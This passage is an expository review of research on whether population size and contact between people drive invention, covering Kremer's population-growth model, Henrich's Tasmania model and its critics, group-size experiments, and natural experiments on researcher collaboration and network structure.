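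Nuvolari replies with more examples, including silk in Lyon, Dutch windmills, Viennese bentwood chairs and the steamboats of the American West. Mechanics in towns on the western rivers greatly improved the steamboats, but people in those towns received only about 40 of the more than 600 American steam-engine patents granted up to 1847. Historians have also found that, of the British and American inventions shown at the Great Exhibition of 1851, at most 36% in any industry were patented. But an inventor who doesn't patent something may be keeping it secret, so low patenting is weak evidence of sharing.

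Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Knowledge Sharing Among Inventors*, make the more modest claim that inventors have long practised collective invention "at times", in some cases alongside patents. That claim seems safe, but as with the lists of multiple discoveries, adding more cases can't show what share of all invention happened this way.

The cases are also mostly success stories. Historians study Cleveland and Cornwall because their furnaces and engines became so good. If firms in other districts shared their designs but made little progress, few people would have reason to write about them. A fair test would compare open and secretive industries that started from the same point, including the ones that failed.

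Another objection is that these firms mainly improved things that already existed. The Newcomen engine, the separate condenser and the Bessemer process all came before the sharing started, and Watt and Bessemer both took out patents. The programmer Eric Raymond, whom Nuvolari quotes, made a similar point about open-source software, which volunteers develop in public. The volunteers can test and improve a program together, but starting one that way is very hard because they need something that runs to work on.

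Improvements can still add up to more than the original invention. The historian David Landes thought that small anonymous gains probably mattered more in the long run than the famous inventions. Watt raised duty from at most 10 million to 26 million. By 1844 the average Cornish engine had about doubled Watt's figure, and the best had almost quadrupled it. Some of that gain, however, came from high-pressure steam, which was itself a large advance.

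## Does a larger population invent more?

Cornish engineers in the 1840s had more engines to learn from than their predecessors in the 1810s, and they built better ones. They also had monthly reports and high-pressure steam, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from having more engines. Isolating the effect of population size requires either a very long stretch of history or groups of different sizes that had no contact with each other. The economist Kremer (1993) tried both approaches in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

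### A million years of population growth

Kremer started from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and if ideas spread, everyone can use them all. Kremer's simplest model therefore has technology growing at a rate proportional to population:

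growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is the number of people and g is how productive each of them is at research.

The other half of the model comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that technology limits how many people can live. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra person leaves less of it for everyone else, and income per head falls:

y = A / pˢ

In this equation y is income per head, A is the level of technology and s is the share of output that goes to land. When income rises above a level near subsistence, the population grows until income is back where it started. Better technology ends up supporting more people instead of richer ones. Kremer considered one third a generous figure for s, and with that figure a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. In general the population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, so

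growth rate of population = (g / s) × p

Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In 1960 three electrical engineers fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated, presumably as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids infinite population because people with high incomes have fewer children, which eventually slows population growth.

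The table shows some of the population estimates Kremer used. Each growth rate is the average up to the next date in his data.

| Date | People, in millions | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
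| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

If the rule held exactly, the last column would be constant. From AD 1 onwards, it stays within a factor of about two in these rows while the population grows 26-fold. However, the full data include periods with no growth, such as the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered China. Across all 37 periods, population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth.

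The early rows fit much worse. In 5000 BC the population was growing about thirteen times as fast as predicted from its size. This has little effect on Kremer's main calculation, because an error of 0.03 percentage points is tiny next to twentieth-century growth rates. He suggests that people settling new land, and biological evolution, may have added to early growth.

Ogburn's growing stock of techniques could also make growth speed up, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Kremer calculated that this would require technology's growth rate to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near that much. This is a good argument against the stock of techniques acting alone, but the stock and the number of people could easily act together. The population figures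 also cannot separate the effect of more people from the effect of more thinking time.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that the regions had started with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area. The larger regions should then have advanced faster technologically.

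By 1500 the four regions' technology was in the expected order. The Old World's was the most advanced, followed by that of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians had fewer tools than the mainlanders. If population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including the island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

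Kremer also set the model's research productivity so that it matched the Old World, and then calculated how densely people should have lived elsewhere.

| Region | Land, in millions of km² | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

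The Americas had about six times as many people as Kremer's model predicts. The model also matches the Old World only if people are about six times as productive at research as the world population figures imply. Kremer attributes these mismatches partly to poor data and partly to the simplicity of his equations.

The odds of 1 in 24 also overstate the case, because the regions differed in more than population. A bigger landmass has more climates, more ores and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The Old World also contained many societies that traded with and copied one another, so its lead may owe as much to interaction as to size. But one strength of the comparison is that later inventions can't have caused the differences in land area, as they could have with population.

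The obvious objection is that industrialisation began in Europe, which had 180 million people in 1800 on the estimates Kremer used, while China had 330 million and India 190 million. Kremer replied that a country's technology doesn't depend on its own population as long as ideas can cross borders, however slowly. Belgium was richer than Zaire because it was better at using what the rest of the world had invented.

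He also considered whether crowding might make people too poor to invent. Suppose that a person's chance of inventing something rises with income to the power δ. Extra people lower income, so total invention is proportional to

p^(1 − sδ)

When s is one third, a larger population invents less only if δ is above 3. That would mean halving someone's income cuts their chance of inventing by more than seven eighths, which seems unlikely.

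Kremer reasonably accepted that institutions often matter more than population when one compares countries, or looks at a few centuries instead of many. Population might explain why some part of a large, connected Old World eventually industrialised, but Kremer's model explains almost nothing about why Britain did so before China.

### How Tasmania might have lost its tools

In Kremer's simple model, a small population invents slowly but never loses the technology it has. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a way for a small population to lose technology.

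When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors seem to have had more too. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians probably also lost warm clothing and fishing.

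His explanation is the model of N learners who all copy the most skilled person, with a loss of α and a spread of β. The version given earlier, β ln N − α, takes α to be the average shortfall. Henrich himself defined α as the shortfall of the most common result, which is 0.577β below the average because a few learners do much better than the rest. His equation is therefore

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

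Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners that just keeps a skill alive:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy compared with how much people's results vary. A skill needs about 620 learners at a ratio of 7, about 1,670 at 8, and about 4,550 at 9.

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He halved that number because men and women did different work, then left out children and older people. A group of 800 learners is enough for a skill with a ratio of 7 but not for one with a ratio of 8. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians could also have learned from people in southern Australia.

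The model also allows some crafts to improve while others decay. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from gaining about 0.9β per generation to losing about 0.5β. A skill with a ratio of 7 still improves, but its gain drops from 1.9β to 0.5β. This matches the archaeology fairly well, because Tasmanian stone tools became a little finer during the period when bone tools vanished.

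Nobody has measured α and β for any Tasmanian craft, so it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever disappeared must have been an 8 and whatever survived must have been a 7. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate the two numbers by experiment. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites what seems to be the closest attempt, a study of women in Tonga learning a difficult kind of weaving. The women's skills followed the lopsided curve that the model assumes, and the estimates implied that the skill could decay if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique once, after Europeans arrived, but European contact also changed many other things in Tonga.

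Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their cold, wet climate. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where it is colder still. The Fuegians hunted seals and birds as the Tasmanians did, but they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good reply to the argument from climate, but it doesn't show whether the Fuegians kept their tools because their population was larger or because they had neighbours to learn from.

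### The dispute over the evidence

The anthropologist Dwight Read rejected Henrich's explanation early on. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, his answer to Henrich's defence of it, he objects that models of this kind contradict the data on hunter-gatherers and that fitting one to Tasmania doesn't resolve the contradiction. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson (2019) suggest that complex cultures produce dense populations, rather than the reverse.

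Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the Tasmanian case in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre and strung shell necklaces, all of which look harder. If a population with a shrinking number of learners loses its most difficult skills first, making bone points should have been among the last skills the Tasmanians lost.

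Henrich and his co-authors left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it, but they pointed out that a tool has to be judged along with everything people used it for. Henrich had suggested in 2004 that the Tasmanians used some of their bone tools to make winter clothing, and sewing a warm cloak is much harder than sharpening a bone. It is even uncertain whether the Tasmanians fished, because one archaeologist has argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. It is fairly clear that the Tasmanians gave up bone tools, but the claim that they did so because their population was too small is a guess.

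Vaesen and his co-authors' other main objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They cite studies of small societies in which children learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size makes no difference to skill if children learn only from a parent, or if everyone copies the majority. Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), was more favorable to the model and found that it largely held up under more cautious assumptions about how people learn.

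Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually learn from their parents first and then from someone better if they find one. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that their parents had taught them most things, but young men also learned elephant hunting from great hunters. If learners copy the best person a fraction q of the time and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes

change in average skill = q × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

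The skill changes more slowly, but the number of people needed to keep it is the same. This result depends on the equation's assumption that children lose nothing when they copy a parent. If a little skill is also lost each time a child copies a parent, the group needs more people to make up for it.

Vaesen and his co-authors also note that the model treats a person's skill as fixed, although people get better with practice. A group that lost its best net-makers could spend more time learning to make nets. This might partly make up for the loss, at least for keeping up a skill that someone already has.

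The effect of population size also depends on how one defines complexity. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another, in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* and found that population mattered much less.

### Counting tools

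*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing and other marine tools of ten Oceanic societies around the time Europeans first arrived. Islands with fewer people had simpler toolkits. Islands suit this question because the sea limits contact with outsiders, so an island's population is closer to the number of people who could learn from each other than a mainland society's population would be.

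In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) also found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

Population size does not seem to have the same effect among hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and his co-authors looked for studies that had tested population alongside at least one rival explanation, and found eight. The Oceanic study and one of farmers and herders supported an effect of population. The other six, several of them by Collard, found no effect, and most of these linked differences in toolkits to the risk of going hungry instead.

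Henrich and colleagues dispute the count, arguing that several of the six reuse much of the same data and that one contains no statistical test. They also argue that the researchers measured the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who share what they know, and native groups in western North America traded widely and married into one another. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups as if each had developed its tools alone. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and expecting bigger cities to have more.

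The population figures look unreliable. Henrich and his co-authors checked the source that most of these studies used against an older review of census estimates. They compared 15 Californian groups, and the two sources agreed on only one. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors like that would hide a real effect of population if there were one.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the theory has failed, but it doesn't support the theory. If nobody can tell how many hunter-gatherers learned from one another, their toolkits can't be evidence for or against it. Defining the relevant population as everyone in contact also means that the theory is no longer about size alone. *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2015) makes the same criticism of the earlier models, which do not separate a population's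 size from its density or from how many people each person knows.

The positive findings also have problems. Ten societies is a small sample. Larger societies also have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master things that a part-time one can't, whether or not there are many other blacksmiths to copy. Henrich and his co-authors see specialisation as part of the same process, because knowledge eventually grows beyond what one person can learn.

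Cause and effect are even harder to separate. Better fishing gear feeds more people, so populous islands would have better gear even if having more people had not improved it. Kremer's model includes this effect in the half he took from Malthus.

Languages offer a way around the problem, because a large vocabulary doesn't help feed a larger population. The number of speakers is also a better measure of how many people learn from each other, since people who can't understand each other share few words. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster, though words are much easier to invent than tools such as canoes.

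### Experiments with groups of different sizes

In an experiment, the researcher sets the size of each group, so better tools can't have made a group larger. In 2013 Derex, Beugin and colleagues put people in groups of two to sixteen and had them make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The arrowhead was easy to make but brought a small reward, while the net was harder and brought a larger one. At the start, everyone saw how to make both. Between attempts, they could look at something another group member had made, with the members ranked by score. Larger groups performed better, and smaller groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

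In *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex and colleagues replied that the question determines whether to analyse individuals or whole groups, and that the conclusions must be about whichever was analysed.

Theaverage member's performance matters less to a technology's survival than the group's. Suppose that each person in a pair has a 20% chance of remembering how to make the net, and each person in a group of sixteen has only a 10% chance. The chance that somebody remembers is 36% in the pair and 81% in the larger group. The larger group is much more likely to still have nets, even though its average member is worse at making them.

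Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the knot-tying experiment and a similar one on image editing, giving each participant either one or five people to learn from. Having five helped preserve the skill. Participants knew how well each of the five had done, and in the knot experiment nearly all of them chose to watch only one.

An experiment with paper planes gave a different result. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen showed people planes made by one, two or three others before asking them to build their own. The number of earlier builders made no difference to how far the new planes flew. But everyone had the same total viewing time, so people who saw three planes had less time to study each one.

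In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) corrected this by allowing the same time per plane. They tested 543 students. Some worked in chains of eight generations, seeing one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then building one themselves. Others worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

| What the students learned from | Change in flight distance from first plane to eighth |
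|---|---|
| Only their own earlier planes | +1.38 m |
| One plane from the previous generation | +1.21 m |
| Two planes | +0.22 m |
| Four planes | −0.23 m |

The larger groups did not improve, even though their planes varied more and their best first-generation plane was better, both of which are supposed to help. Students with more planes to look at still tended to copy the better ones, but they copied less accurately. Fay and his co-authors suspect that people can't keep the designs, construction methods and flight distances of four planes in mind at once. Students who saw four planes also made more complicated ones, which may have been harder to copy.

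A student who worked alone and made eight attempts improved about as much as eight students who each made one attempt and passed on the results. So for this task, there was no sign that different minds did better than one mind with the same number of tries. Fay and his co-authors warn against reading much into the comparison, because the students working alone had far more practice at building planes. Most students have also been folding paper planes since childhood, so it would be surprising if improving them required a large group of people.

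The experiments differ in how easily people could ignore bad examples. In those where larger groups helped, participants could see the scores and choose to learn from the best person, whereas Fay's students had to look at every plane, including the poor ones. In Henrich's equation, the whole benefit of a larger population is β ln N, the best person's lead over the average. Learners get that benefit only if they find the best person and copy them well.

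This may also explain why a separate experiment found that larger groups did not produce more complex folk tales. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* notes an argument that population may matter less for things like stories, where greater complexity brings no clear advantage. People can see which net catches more fish, but it is much less obvious which version of a story to copy.

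Another psychologist, J. P. Martens, replied to the paper-plane study that the conditions under which larger populations help are probably common. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) agree that larger populations may help, but think something besides size may be necessary. One candidate is how people are connected. In the computer model in *Divide and conquer*, a population of a given size accumulates most when it is partly split into separate groups.

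Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, still holds that larger and better-connected populations accumulate culture faster and can sustain more complex technologies. By his formula, going from one learner to sixteen helps as much as going from 1,000 to 16,000, because both multiply the number by sixteen. But nobody in a town of 16,000 can look at everyone's work, as someone in a group of sixteen can, so the extra people help only if news of the best work spreads.

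## When does contact between researchers help, and when does it hurt?

Able researchers seek each other out, so those with many colleagues might publish more even if the contact doesn't help them. To isolate the effect of contact, economists have looked for events that separated researchers or brought them together for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Lost journals and closed saloons

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its former allies. Germans had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so American chemists, for example, were losing touch with much of the best work in their field.

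Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, first checked that the links had broken. In 160 leading journals, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to research from home, a drop of about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in this way, as they presumably would have if scientists had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism.

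The researchers then compared American biochemists, who had built on top research from abroad, with American biologists, who had built on top research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on research from the enemy camp also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

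The war disrupted much else, but the result holds without the chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas. More than 6,500 obituaries also show that scientists who had relied on foreign work did not die at a higher rate than others. This is strong evidence that researchers need other people's ideas, but weaker evidence that they need conversation, because an American who lost his German journals lost knowledge whether or not he had ever met a German.

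The damage was also uneven. Scientists who relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. Whether a scientist could read the few best foreigners, and was good enough to use their work, seems to have mattered more than how many foreigners he could read.

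Alcohol prohibition in the United States disrupted a more casual kind of contact. Working men spent their evenings in saloons, where men from different firms in the same trade talked shop. Some saloons had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". The most common occupations among inventors in 1910 included machinist, carpenter and labourer, so many inventors were probably regulars.

US states banned alcohol at different times before the national ban of 1920. *Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) compares counties that lost their saloons to a state ban with counties in the same state that had already closed theirs. Patenting fell by 8 to 18% where saloons had just closed. Andrews raised the estimate to 13 to 35% in a 2023 research brief for the Cato Institute. The fall was steepest in the first few years, and patenting was roughly back to its old level after five or six, presumably because people had found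 other places to meet.

Andrews tried to rule out other explanations. Patenting didn't drop in states where voters rejected prohibition, so hostility to alcohol wasn't enough to reduce it. Women, who weren't welcome in saloons, patented about as much as before. The fall was larger in counties that had more bartenders per head before prohibition, and smaller where men could gather at the barbershop instead.

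This is unusually good evidence that interaction matters separately from population size, because the same people still lived in the same places. It is also slight evidence against the idea that invention depends on time to think, since men who could no longer spend the evening in a saloon had, if anything, more hours to think alone.

It is less certain how the saloons helped, because the two versions of the study differ on what inventors did next. In the 2021 draft, inventors who already had patents worked less with their old partners and relatively more with new ones. In the 2023 brief, they had trouble finding new partners and kept working with their old ones at about the same rate.

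### New neighbours and arranged meetings

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) found that two labs on the Jussieu university campus in Paris became 3.5 times as likely to work together once they were neighbours. In 1996 a report on the dangers of asbestos led the French government to ban it from public buildings, and the campus was full of it. Over the next 17 years the labs moved in five waves, often at short notice and with little say in where they went.

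When the moves separated two neighbouring labs, they did not collaborate significantly less. To explain why moving apart had less effect than moving together, Catalini distinguishes the difficulty of finding a partner from the difficulty of carrying out a project together. If distance mattered mainly because it makes joint work harder, moving labs apart should have undone the effect of moving them together. It seems that scientists mainly needed help finding each other. Clancy concludes more broadly that physical closeness is very important for starting a working relationship and much less important for maintaining one.

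Labs that shared a location were 1.36 times as likely to produce a joint paper in the most-cited quarter, but they also produced more weak joint papers. This would make sense if easier contact makes mediocre ideas worth trying and good ideas worth more effort. Neighbouring labs also grew more alike in the topics they chose and the papers they cited, while separated labs grew less alike.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues arranged the meetings themselves. Harvard Medical School was offering grants for new uses of medical imaging, and anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned 402 people to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40, where they spent 90 minutes looking at each other's posters and talking. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all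 the posters and contact details, so the only added benefit of sharing a room was the conversation.

Among pairs of researchers who had shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms. This is a 75% increase, but a room of 34 people contains 561 possible pairs, so an evening produced less than one extra pair of co-applicants per room. The result is significant at the 5% or 10% level depending on the statistical model, which isn't overwhelming evidence for such a large experiment.

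In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed the same people's publications for six years. Pairs who met and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. Same-field pairs who had talked also cited each other several times less than pairs from more distant fields who hadn't met. Lane and colleagues suspect this is because people from the same field may see each other as competitors.

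This is a little surprising, because in the short run the meetings had especially encouraged pairs from the same clinical area to apply for grants together. People in the same area may find it easy to write a proposal in four weeks but then discover that they have little to teach each other. The long-run figures must be based on few collaborations, though, because people in the same room rarely applied together.

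### Dismissed colleagues and Soviet mathematicians

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years physics and chemistry departments had lost about 13% of their scientists, and mathematics departments 18%. The losses were uneven, with some departments losing nobody while others lost people as eminent as Albert Einstein. If working beside brilliant colleagues makes a scientist more productive, productivity should have fallen most among those who stayed in the worst-hit departments.

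*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no evidence that the number or quality of colleagues in a department affected the output of those who stayed. Waldinger got the same result in an earlier draft (2009) when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism as peers, so theoretical physicists were grouped only with other theoretical physicists.

In that draft he also looked at co-authors, many of whom worked at other universities. Physicists who lost a co-author of average quality produced about 13% less, and chemists 16.5% less. Losing a co-author made no difference if the two hadn't published together in the previous four years. These declines are somewhat larger than the decline among co-authors of the eminent life scientists who died.

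The dismissals are evidence against the idea that a good department improves everyone in it, but they don't show that contact between researchers is unhelpful. German physicists and chemists often wrote to each other, and a physicist in Göttingen may have had more contact with a correspondent in Berlin than with a colleague next door. Jussieu's scientists also gained from being near people they hadn't known before, whereas colleagues in a German department had usually known each other for years. Waldinger could not observe collaborations that would have started later if the dismissed scientists had stayed.

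The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly increased contact between Soviet and American mathematicians. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% to the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). For decades, Soviet authorities had opened their mathematicians' letters and restricted where they could publish, and the two countries' mathematicians had developed different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

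Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' to those in fields where the Soviets were weak. After Soviet mathematicians came to the United States, the first group's output fell and they became less likely to write a highly cited paper, even though they might have been expected to gain the most from the newcomers. Weaker mathematicians in the overlapping fields more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing.

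The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so Americans and Soviets together produced about as much as the Americans alone would have been expected to produce. The most likely reason is competition for places, since the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew and readers had no more time than before. Under those limits, good new theorems can push other good theorems out of the journals even if nobody's thinking gets worse.

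For that reason, the study is better evidence about the mathematics profession than about mathematical ideas. The number of published papers can't rise much unless journals print more pages, even if the papers improve. Students of the Soviet émigrés had more productive careers than other students at the same universities, which suggests they learned something valuable. But students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields lost more productivity in total than the émigrés' students gained.

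### How copying a leader can stop progress

Contact can also do harm when there is plenty of room for everyone, because people copy whoever is ahead.

Suppose two workshops are each improving a different pump design, and each can add one point of performance a week. The first design scores 6 and can't get beyond 7. The second scores only 4 but could reach 10. If the engineers can see each other's work, everyone adopts the first design at once. They reach 7 after a week and stop there, so nobody develops the second design to 10.

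If the workshops don't communicate, the second one's pump catches up after three weeks, with a score of 7, and scores 10 after six weeks. If the engineers wait until then to compare results, everyone gets the better pump. If they compare after two weeks, when the first pump scores 7 and the second scores 6, they drop the better design a week before it would have caught up.

In 2007 the political scientists David Lazer and Allan Friedman built a computer model of this problem. In a public version of the model, Modeling Commons' *Problem Solving in Networks*, each simulated person starts with a random string of ones and zeros as their solution. How much each digit helps depends on some of the others, so a change that improves one solution can make another worse. At each step, a person copies the best solution among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise they change one digit and keep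 the change if it helps.

When everyone could see everyone else's solutions, the group quickly found a decent one and then stopped improving, because they were all trying small changes to the same solution. When people stood in a line and saw only their neighbors' solutions, good ones spread slowly and the group eventually did better. So the best network depended on how long the group had.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in models where scientists choose between two methods and learn only from results. His example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a pathologist examined samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, probably because he had used an unsuitable stain. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

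For example, an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Three teams each give the new drug to ten patients. They will go back to the old drug if fewer than half recover.

If the teams pool their results, they have thirty patients, and the chance that fewer than fifteen recover is about 10%. In that case all three teams abandon the better drug. Nobody gives it to any more patients, so no later result can correct the mistake. If each team looks only at its own ten patients, it is more likely to be misled, with a probability of about 17%. But all three teams give up only if all three are unlucky:

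0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005

Keeping the teams apart cuts the chance of losing the new drug from 10% to about 0.5%, with the same thirty patients. But it also leaves a 42% chance that at least one team is misled and keeps giving its patients the worse drug until it hears from the others.

In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor examined Zollman's model under a much wider range of conditions. They found that limiting contact helped only when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, each study produced little data, or the two methods were nearly equally good. Otherwise, the fully connected group was just as likely to reach the right answer and did so sooner.

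The same is true of the drug example. With 100 patients per team instead of ten, the pooled results would mislead everyone less than one time in a thousand. Keeping the teams separate would then add almost no safety, and there would still be about a 5% chance that at least one of them started out with the wrong drug.

This seriously weakens any general advice to keep scientists apart. Scientists usually can't tell beforehand whether a problem is hard, so they can't save the advice for hard problems, even if those are where a community most needs help because easy ones get solved under any arrangement. There are also other ways to keep an idea alive. Zollman's later work shows that stubborn scientists have the same effect as missing links between scientists, and a funding agency could pay one team to keep testing the unpopular drug.

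### What people do in real networks

People don't follow the rules of these models, so researchers then tested networks of real people. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. The players searched a map for hidden oil, and each could see what a few others had found. Mason and Watts designed the map so that, according to the models, networks where news travels slowly should have done better, but the groups where news travelled fast did better.

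They attribute this to how people chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network and on how much better the best spot was than the next best. In Lazer and Friedman's model, anyone who sees a better solution always copies it, whereas a real player may keep searching for something even better. However, every player had only three direct contacts, so even the fastest networks were far from the full contact that hurts results most in the models.

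In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a more realistic task, a data science competition. They randomly assigned people to teams and ran two teams at a time on the same problem, one with a fast network and one with a slow one. Brackbill concludes in his dissertation, *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, that slower networks improve a group's performance on complex problems.

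The two experiments had opposite results, which may be because people used their contacts differently. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can either copy a contact's solution or work with the contact on one that neither would have found alone. In the model, slow networks do better than highly connected ones when people mostly copy, but worse when they mostly collaborate. Groups can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. This explanation is plausible, but the model doesn't show that Mason and Watts's players were collaborating in this sense.

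In 2016, Derex and Boyd tested partial contact by comparing fully connected groups with groups of the same size split into subgroups that had some exchange. Participants could improve a virtual product along more than one path, and the most complex products required combining results from different paths. In fully connected groups, people copied the most successful member and soon all followed the same path. Divided groups kept more variety and made complex products that no fully connected group made.

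The task was designed to reward variety. If a single path had led to the best product, the divided groups would have wasted some of their effort. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real technologies require such combinations, though bicycles and steamboats suggest that many do.

The kind of information people share also matters. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave 16-person groups a complex problem that required collecting facts and working out an answer. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also knew each other, people found more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. An organisation that wants variety in both might at first let people share data freely but ask them not to share their interpretations.

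The same three researchers later varied when people could see each other's answers. *Collective cognition* summarises the result: people who influence each other have a better average answer than people working alone, but their best answer is worse. People who saw others' work only from time to time got the higher average without the drop in their best answers. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who runs a research group, since changing the timing of meetings is much easier than deciding who may talk to whom.

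### Large teams and distant ones

The largest body of evidence about working together comes from publication records. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that small teams more often introduced something new, while large teams developed existing ideas. As teams grew from one person to fifty, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles on the disruption index, which measures this difference, and their patents fell by about 30.

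Wu and his co-authors found that the same people produced less disruptive work when they joined larger teams. Large teams may also do different kinds of research, such as using a particle accelerator, which needs hundreds of people, to test a theory that one person wrote down decades earlier. But the study found that subject matter explained only a small part of the pattern.

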